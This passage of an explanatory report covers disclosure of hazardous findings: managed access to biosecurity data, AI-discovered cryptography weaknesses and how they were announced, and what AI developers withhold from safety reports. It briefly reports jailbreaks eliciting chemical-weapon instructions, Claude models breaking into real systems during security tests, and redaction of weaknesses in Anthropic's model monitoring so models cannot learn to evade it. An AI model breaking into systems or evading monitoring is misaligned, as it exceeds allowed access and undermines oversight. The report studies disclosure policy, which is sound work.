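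Alexanian said that asking about uplift also let the authors publish more than they otherwise would have, and that readers who compare the preprint with the final paper will find a lot of information added back. Earlier warnings about AI and biology had contained little data, so even the preprint persuaded some scientists who had read them.

However, uplift can change, and the code is the tier most likely to stop being worth keeping secret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says that this ability could undermine access restrictions and that the institute expects agents to get better at it. The Paraphrase code links tools that are already free, so a good agent might soon save an attacker much of the work that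 the code would. The screening results should be harder to recreate because they also depend on the companies' software.

Some participants in the National Academies workshop doubted that tiers could work. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that a biological design system is hard to share partially, because people either have access to it or they don't, and that the owner loses control of it once anyone has a copy. Separating the data from the code partly answers his first objection, because a researcher who only wants to test a screening tool doesn't need the code. His second objection still applies to any material that approved users can copy. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press still favoured releasing material in stages, because publication is irreversible.

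### How the access scheme works

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Before receiving anything, approved users sign an agreement that is suited to the material and includes a promise not to disclose it.

Alexanian and her colleagues borrowed from the checks that DNA companies make on their customers. They wanted to approve most people with a legitimate purpose, so they focused on reasons to reject someone. An applicant without a recognisable institution can explain why. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree. This is fairer to researchers from small or little-known institutions. It could also show a dishonest applicant which part of the story to improve, but the committee would see both versions.

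The scheme also allows the material to be declassified when the risks subside, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews permanently, following the model of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which is funded for as long as the university exists.

These arrangements solve several of the problems that defeated the influenza plan. One organisation, IBBIS, stores the material and decides who qualifies for access. As a private body in Geneva, it doesn't have to answer requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. Enforcement is weaker, because IBBIS can hold a user to a contract but can't undo a leak.

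Declassification is the vaguest part of the scheme. Microsoft's announcement does not say who will judge whether the risks have subsided, or by what test. Navaie's form, like the American classification rules, would require a date or condition for reconsidering the restrictions. Without one, a permanently funded scheme could easily keep material restricted long after it has stopped being dangerous.

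A rich company paid for the Paraphrase Project's arrangement and a nonprofit took on the work, but few research teams could afford to copy all of it. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that managed access would be expensive, that independent academics and small start-ups don't have the money, and that governments would need to help pay. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, which stores and publishes research data, thought the technical side could be fairly easy but found it harder to say who should be responsible. She warned against leaving the job to researchers.

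### What has happened since publication

There appear to be no public figures on how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it has approved or refused, or how long decisions take. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the scheme lets outsiders check the study or mostly keeps them out. IBBIS could publish these numbers without revealing anything hazardous, and they would help other journals decide whether to accept papers on the same terms.

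At least one later study has used the scheme. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the repaired screening software further and placed their supplementary data with IBBIS because of the information hazard. They concluded that the software works against today's widely used design tools, but that developers urgently need new kinds of screening for better design tools. Wittmann, Horvitz, Diggans and Alexanian worked on both studies, so the later one shows that the scheme can be reused but not that other teams want it. However, Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to other people about a similar process for their data.

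Similar ideas appeared elsewhere in 2026, though none is known to derive from this case. They include the Biosecurity Data Levels and Carter and Butchello's framework for biological AI models. Two sets of test questions for AI models, both from July, are closer to the Paraphrase Project because they restrict parts of a single piece of research.

*BioDisclose* (2026) keeps its unredacted high-risk questions and the most severe answers out of public repositories. Applicants for this material must explain why they want it and how they will protect it, and may receive only the part they need. They must also agree not to use it to make a model more capable.

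*BioTIER* (2026) sorts 542 questions into three sets and requires extra vetting for the most sensitive one. The sets also guide what AI models should answer. A model would refuse the most dangerous questions from everyone, answer the middle set for verified researchers, and answer the harmless set for anyone.

All of these schemes depend on researchers' willingness to use them. A journal can require tiers only for work that researchers submit to it, and Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications. They post their models and results on their own websites, where no editor or reviewer can ask them to withhold anything.

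## How were the cryptography findings of late 2026 disclosed?

In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly had to decide for itself how much to publish about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secure. It published two attacks in July and four papers about the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards on 30 November. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

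Cryptographic systems rely on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most of today's web traffic, use problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a computer, but organisations are gradually moving to "post-quantum" systems designed to resist one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the main post-quantum standards, and several of them use mathematical objects called lattices.

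### From full papers to a bare warning

| | July attacks | Lattice attack | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the company went public | 28 July | 30 November | 5 December |
| What they affect | A proposed signature system and a weakened version of a common cipher | Post-quantum standards, but only if someone made them far larger | Some cryptography in current use |
| What the public received | The methods | The methods | A warning, a list of standards that are safe and advice to switch to them |

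Anthropic's July attacks were the easiest to publish. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, explains that one of them roughly halved the strength in bits of HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature system that was still a candidate for a future standard. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 makes a system enormously weaker, although 64 bits is still a lot of work. Anthropic's code broke only a weakened practice version of HAWK, which the designers had provided as a challenge, and this took a few hours. Doubling the length of HAWK's keys would restore its strength but make it slower, and speed was its main advantage.

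The other July attack improved on earlier attacks against AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds, but it worked only on a version with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither result let anyone read a real message, and the HAWK paper warned the people evaluating the system before anyone depended on it. Green was more worried that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, which suggests that other people with capable AI models could find similar flaws.

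The July and November papers both described methods, the fifth rung of the ladder of detail, while the joint statement gave little more than the general domain, about the second rung. Anthropic therefore published less detail as its findings came closer to systems that people use, which is what graded disclosure recommends. Outsiders can check how severe the published attacks are, but for the others they have to rely on the companies and a few government agencies.

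### Why the lattice attack was harmless at real key sizes

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. The NIST standards use lattices with a repeating structure, which keeps the keys short and the calculations fast. Anthropic's attack exploits that structure, but it needs a quantum computer and is useful only when the lattice is very large.

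A faster attack can be useless in practice. For example, suppose the old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²) steps (both formulas are invented).

| Size of the lattice (*n*) | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^5,120 |

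The work required by the new attack grows much more slowly, so it is far better than the old attack at the bottom of the table. At the top, it is far worse than the old attack it was supposed to replace, and even the old attack is infeasible there.

The real formulas are more complicated, but the standards are similarly near the top of the table. They use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, according to the security firm Trail of Bits' guide *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of two of these standards would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Stronger versions of those two standards add more lattice components of size 256 instead of making each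 one larger, so they don't move down the table.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave another reason for calm in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026). Apparently, people usually combine these lattice systems with an older system, so an attacker has to break both. This protection is less reassuring if the older system is among those with undisclosed weaknesses.

The attack may well improve. Aaronson points out that researchers often make impractical algorithms much faster, and he no longer considers the structured problems hard for a quantum computer. The review group also expects improvements soon, but says it is unclear whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. Publishing the papers therefore carried some long-term risk. But attackers can't use the method without a machine that doesn't exist, while cryptographers can start looking for better designs at once. Ryan thought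 it would take weeks or months to work out what the result means for the standards, and advised organisations already using them to do nothing for now, because changing their systems in a hurry was more likely to cause a security problem.

### The cryptographers who checked the result

Anthropic shared its lattice results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. Some of these cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on disclosing breaks in cryptographic systems, communicating with the people affected and preparing for future breaks. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Matthew Green, who had written about the July attacks. Most are academics, a few have ties to companies such as IBM, and all serve in a personal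 capacity. None is listed as working for Anthropic, OpenAI or a government.

The group became public on 29 November. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that rumours of AI breaking encryption were already spreading, without any public evidence of a practical break. The group's assessment came out the next day alongside Anthropic's papers, so readers who couldn't follow the mathematics could learn immediately from independent experts that the standards were not in danger. The two weeks of private review made this possible, because the group had to optimise the attack before it could estimate the cost.

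The assessment advises continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer would break the older systems with far less effort. It says organisations should choose the highest security level they can support, combine systems based on different mathematics and make each one easy to replace. It also recommends that NIST standardise more kinds of system, even if they are less efficient.

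The group also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptographers trust a system largely because capable people have failed to break it, so a failed attack is useful evidence if readers know how hard the attacker tried. Anthropic had already done some of this, reporting that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices using quantum computers. The group considered this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

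Reporting failed attacks is harder when a company is also keeping a successful one secret. If it says that it tested ten systems and lists the nine that resisted, readers can work out which one it broke. The joint statement already narrows the possibilities a little by saying that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. A company could avoid revealing more by reporting only on systems that its secret finding doesn't affect and not saying how many others it tested, or by waiting until people have replaced the weak system.

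### Rumours and a guessed title

Word of Anthropic's lattice results got out before the two weeks ended. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, employees posted vague hints on social media and researchers claimed to have seen the findings. Some people thought AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption.

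When commenters on his blog asked about the rumours, Aaronson said he had heard of a real result, and also rumours of much worse ones that he could neither confirm nor dismiss. Hundreds of people on social media called him irresponsible or worse. His situation shows that a finding is hard to keep secret once many people know about it, because someone who won't lie can reveal that it exists just by declining to deny it.

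Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed, published a hash of the paper's title to prove that he knew of the paper without revealing it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the hash alone, but anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and check whether it matches. Michael DeBono used two AI models to produce plausible titles until the hash of one title matched Hoskinson's.

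Titles of mathematical papers are easy to guess because they use a limited stock of technical phrases. If someone can narrow a title to a billion possible wordings, an ordinary computer can check them all against the hash within minutes. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it and revealing the string later. The title also revealed the main result, because it named the type of attack and the type of lattice. DeBono found the title only hours before Anthropic published the papers, so it did little harm, but the same mistake with a dangerous finding could have helped attackers work out where to look.

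### Conflicting official warnings

The public first heard officially of the undisclosed weaknesses on Wednesday 2 December, three days before the companies confirmed them. That day, the National Security Agency (NSA) took part in two statements that could easily give readers opposite impressions.

The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, in a notice quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The agency said the new discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". But in a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office, it said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic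 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The two statements are compatible, though neither explains how. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, so an agency with long-lived secrets has to act well before an attack becomes practical. Someone logging in to a bank has much less to worry about. The agencies might have avoided some of the confusion by putting both points in one document.

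The same day, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster migration. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Unusual warnings attract attention, and this one left people mostly wondering how bad the secret might be.

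Speculation quickly followed, though none of the accounts below is confirmed. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the government or the AI companies had briefed his firm and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA had also published guidance telling operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, used that guidance to guess which algorithms were weak. Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him of a break in one widely used elliptic curve, but noted that cryptographers call a system "broken" long before anyone can exploit it.

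Others urged calm. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). By Saturday, a US official was telling reporters that "the world is not ending" and that people didn't have to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The companies' joint statement came out the same day.

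The most useful official confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His centre learned of the discovery from the NSA, so he isn't wholly independent, but he has no AI product to sell.

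### The fall in cryptocurrency prices

Bitcoin fell 29%, from $61,243 on 1 December to $43,303 on 5 December, according to the Axios report *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026). All cryptocurrencies together lost more than $420 billion in a week, about a fifth of their value, including $203 billion in 24 hours.

The warnings started the fall, but borrowing made it worse. Many cryptocurrency investors buy with borrowed money and have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further. More than 500,000 traders had to sell for this reason, and on Friday evening bitcoin lost about 10% in half an hour. The joint statement barely helped. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose about $1,400, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

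It is hard to say how much of this loss came from the companies' silence. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to confirm that an owner has authorised a payment. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect that mathematics, investors were responding to a real risk, and a more detailed announcement might have made prices fall faster. If they don't, saying so could have saved investors a great deal of money, but attackers would also have learned which system to rule out.

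### Did the companies withhold the right things?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' ability to break cryptography to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and argue that anyone can deal with the problem by following the NSA's advice.

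The best argument for withholding the methods is that they would mostly help attackers. A company can replace an old encryption system without knowing how the attack on it works, just as a computer owner can install a patch without understanding the flaw.

However, replacing cryptography takes much longer than installing a patch. Even with their expertise and advance notice, Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish their own migration until the first half of 2027, and smaller organisations will probably need longer. Under the rediscovery model, a long repair gives attackers more time to find the weaknesses themselves. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, although they don't say whether they found the same ones. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". They haven't set a date or condition for publishing the methods.

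The case for withholding the name of the algorithm is weaker. Attackers would learn where to search, but they already knew from the announcement that there was something to find. If an attacker would otherwise spread its efforts evenly over five families of algorithms, naming one would cut the search to a fifth, though perhaps that would be only a small help to a well-funded state. Naming the algorithm would also help defenders, because an organisation with thousands of systems could start with the weakest. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to* (2026) also notes that nobody has said whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the systems completely. The companies could have clarified this without naming an algorithm.

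The companies also withheld exact discovery timelines, without explaining why. Dates might help a rival work out which models could make the discovery, but they would also let outsiders check the companies' claim to have reported the weaknesses "promptly".

Aaronson complained of too much caution about the lattice attack, which everyone agreed was no imminent danger, and didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as rumours began. The delay let reviewers prepare an assessment, which probably prevented some panic when the papers appeared. But in the meantime Anthropic could have announced that it had a theoretical result, that the attack needed a quantum computer and was impractical, and that the papers would follow on 30 November. The notice would have helped attackers very little and made the wilder rumours easier to dismiss.

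Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust cryptography only if it survives determined attacks, and that a few companies or countries can't contain mathematical discoveries. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and the article declares this interest.

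The joint statement cites Goldwasser in defence of the companies' research. Her argument is also a reason not to rely on secrecy for long, because adversaries who can repeat the research can make the same discovery. It is also in tension with another promise the companies made, to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, because outside cryptographers need that kind of help to test the systems everyone uses. If the companies don't make exceptions for them, more of this testing will happen inside the companies.

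The Rupture Brief, a small newsletter, warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, makes a fuller case in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, said almost nothing. Its statement of 3 December expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones, but apparently didn't address the secret findings.

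Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. This is a serious objection to vague warnings, since an organisation that doesn't know which systems are weak may try to replace everything at once. But knowing the details might make organisations rush even more if the details were alarming.

He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret for spying. There is no public evidence that it did. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an agency that had known for years might not have told its allies. Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

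## What do AI developers withhold, and who can check?

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public to believe in weaknesses they would not describe. OpenAI had asked for similar trust in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Two students at Brown University had already published their copy by then. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

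Nobody could tell whether the delay had worked or OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, because nobody knew what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. But the delay did give outside researchers some months to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it.

Developers still give different users different levels of access to their models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. But much of the argument is now about the evidence on models, since developers sell a model to the public while withholding part of their case that it is safe to sell.

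### What the latest model reports contain

Anthropic judges biological and chemical danger against two thresholds. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It called the judgement much less clear for Mythos 5, released in June, than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

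| Subject | How the result reaches the public |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry (Anthropic) | A verdict on two thresholds, supported by expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests |
| Cybersecurity (Anthropic) | Test results compared with those of earlier models |
| Cybersecurity (OpenAI) | A verdict, benchmark scores and a description in words of flaws the model found |
| Nuclear weapons (Anthropic) | No results, because the government holds the sensitive details |

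Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview has sections on two uplift trials, one about virology protocols and one about a catastrophic scenario. Their inclusion is a welcome surprise, since the Frontier Model Forum was especially cautious about uplift trials. Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro summarised hacking ability by counting solved challenges, and gave its conclusion about biology in words. That report is now a year old and covers the previous generation of model.

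Readers learn little from a developer's verdict if the developer can change the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons in the summer. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new definition. Someone who read only the verdicts would see no change, even though the verdict might have been different under the old wording.

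In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought the new wording described a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other scenarios. He also wanted a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to trigger it. Publishing scores alongside verdicts would help, because past scores stay the same even if a company redefines a threshold.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under its policy, this means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes one result behind the rating: Astra found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks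 in check* gives two scores that OpenAI reported, 100% on the ExploitBench test and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The perfect score is less informative because it doesn't show how far Astra's ability extends beyond the test.

Anthropic redacts its risk reports, which cover the dangers of all its models. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Its August 2026 report also left out specific weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its own models, to keep those details out of search indexes and training data, according to rud.is (2026), a cybersecurity blog. Otherwise, a future model trained on the public web could learn how to evade monitoring. This is a sensible addition, because most disclosure schemes consider only human readers.

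### Test questions that stay private

Developers often use test questions that they can't publish. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists correctly answered only about 22% of the questions in their own specialities. The test's makers keep the questions private but share them with developers and selected researchers.

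OpenAI's easier format had hidden o3's improvement on this test. The test's makers could reveal the improvement because OpenAI wasn't the only one with the questions. A private test can therefore support an outside check as long as someone other than the company selling the model can run it.

WMDP, another widely used test, has 3,668 public multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They leave out the most hazardous material and cover related knowledge instead. Anyone can run the test and criticise its questions, but it measures a substitute for dangerous knowledge, and a model may have seen the answers in training. Keeping questions private reduces the second problem without eliminating it. The Next Web reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into the company's training data despite a mechanism for keeping them out.

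### Flaws in safeguards

Developers also decide who may talk about jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Anthropic handled reports about weapons of mass destruction privately and reports about hacking fairly openly.

| | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
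| Who may report | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Secrecy agreement | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | Yes | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than severity. Anthropic opened the cyber channel after a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to act against the model. At that point, the company badly needed to show that it had a credible process. The timing fits this explanation, but severity could account for part of the difference. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, nobody can take the explanation back, so there is a good case for vetting the people who collect such answers.

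That case ends, or at least weakens greatly, once the developer has fixed the flaw. A researcher could then say that a jailbreak had existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took, without repeating the method or the model's answers. The severity of the possible harm is hard to use as a reason for permanently banning even this disclosure. Such a ban mostly protects the company's reputation, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue.

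The secrecy agreements may also leave other companies exposed, because a researcher who has signed one can't be sure they're allowed to warn another developer about the same jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's members can pass such warnings to each other, but the researcher has to rely on them to do it.

Most other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a programme for reporting flaws isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from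 a few examples.

They want developers to publish their criteria for grading severity, let an independent expert hear appeals, and allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Later, an independent clearing house could take reports, grade them and warn every affected company at once, much as CERT/CC does for software. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he knows the system well but has a stake in how it changes. The proposal would address a conflict of interest, because a developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model looks better when the grades are low.

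### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must justify their redactions, but the law does not appoint anyone to review the justifications. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could also compare the published text with the unredacted version, which developers must keep for five years. The law does not make the unredacted version public after that.

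California's emergency services office gets a little more information than the public does. Large developers must regularly send it summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the state's public-records law doesn't cover these summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed a version in June 2025 that would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety plan, redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. The rewritten law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

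Regulators see the most in the European Union. Developers that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must normally send the European AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models by the time they put it on the market. They may redact the report only if national security law requires it. The public receives a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Developers can remove anything from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

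The code also makes verdicts easier to check. It requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, as quoted in METR's comparison of company policies. An official with the full report can then ask how close the model came to that tier.

Under the American laws, the public mostly learns that something was withheld and why, while the European code lets officials read the withheld material. Neither helps much if officials can't judge what they read or can't discuss the problems they find. The best arrangement would combine the two, with a regulator that reads everything and publishes a short opinion on whether the redactions were necessary.

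### Reviewers who see the full text

Government institutes can already do some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. A government body can also compare a model's answers with secrets that companies aren't allowed to see, and it could write the independent statements that STREAM accepts. But officials may be reluctant to publish criticism of companies that cooperate voluntarily.

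Private reviewers have published more detailed criticism. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR then reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which said there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude models automating research. Anthropic based that conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether its best model at the time could soon replace a junior researcher.

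METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found a serious fault in the unpublished questionnaire. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so all 16 could have thought there was a 40% chance and still chosen the most reassuring answer. Five first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct this claim. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own tests, and called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

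Outsiders could not have found these problems without the questionnaire, which contains nothing that would help an attacker. The review is also good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access.

However, Anthropic could redact or veto the review. It did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Even if a company never uses its veto, a reviewer may soften its criticism to avoid one. Anthropic limited this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. For its later evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

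Preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal problems too. In summer 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered his questions, including whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic says its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR. They found a fourth incident in that set, and Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

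Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, which took 24 minutes and had access to internal documents, messages and code. Claude objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models behave. It thought the company could have published a version without the sensitive details, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

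Claude is not an independent reviewer of its own maker, as it pointed out itself. But its objection is specific, and anyone with access to the full text could easily test it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can now demand an outside review of these reports, but had not done so for this one, according to both The Next Web and thezvi.

According to a news story on Webull, an investment site, Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose any redactions and allows it to divide the unredacted text among several reviewers. Dividing the text limits the damage if one reviewer leaks. But it may also mean that nobody outside the company sees the whole argument, and a weak argument can look sound when each reviewer reads only part of it.

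### Committing to a document with a hash

A developer that can't show a document to anyone yet can use a hash to prove later that it hasn't changed the text. For example, a developer might decide before a test that a score above 60% would count as dangerous, but want to keep that threshold secret until the test is over.

1. The developer writes down the threshold and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the hash of the whole text and publishes only the hash, with the date.
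3. It runs the test.
4. It reveals the text and the random string.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash again and see whether it matches the published one.

If the hashes match, the developer chose the threshold before it saw the result. Finding a different text with the same hash would take far more computing power than anyone has. The random string stops people from guessing the text, as happened with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper.

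A hash does not show that the text is true or complete. A dishonest developer could also publish many hashes and later reveal only the convenient text. Ten yes-or-no predictions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a developer that published a hash of each set could appear to have predicted all ten results. Developers should therefore say in advance what each hash is for and eventually reveal every text.

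Developers could use the same method for redactions by publishing a hash of each removed passage, along with a date for releasing the passage or explaining a delay. Reviewers could then confirm that the passage they read was the one the developer had removed, and the public could check it again on the release date. This would take little work, and it would make California's requirement that developers keep the full text for five years much more useful.

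### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a judge at a giant-pumpkin show says she can tell bought pumpkins from home-grown ones, but won't explain how because cheats would adapt. The organisers have one pumpkin of each kind. They toss a coin out of her sight to choose one, show it to her and ask which it is. They repeat this 20 times. If she were guessing, she would have about one chance in a million of being right every time. The organisers already know the right answers, so all they learn is that she has a method.

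In March 2026 Google used a much more complicated version to announce a better quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Google said in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) that it had consulted the US government and wanted to let people verify the danger without giving attackers a plan. It estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of the earlier estimate.

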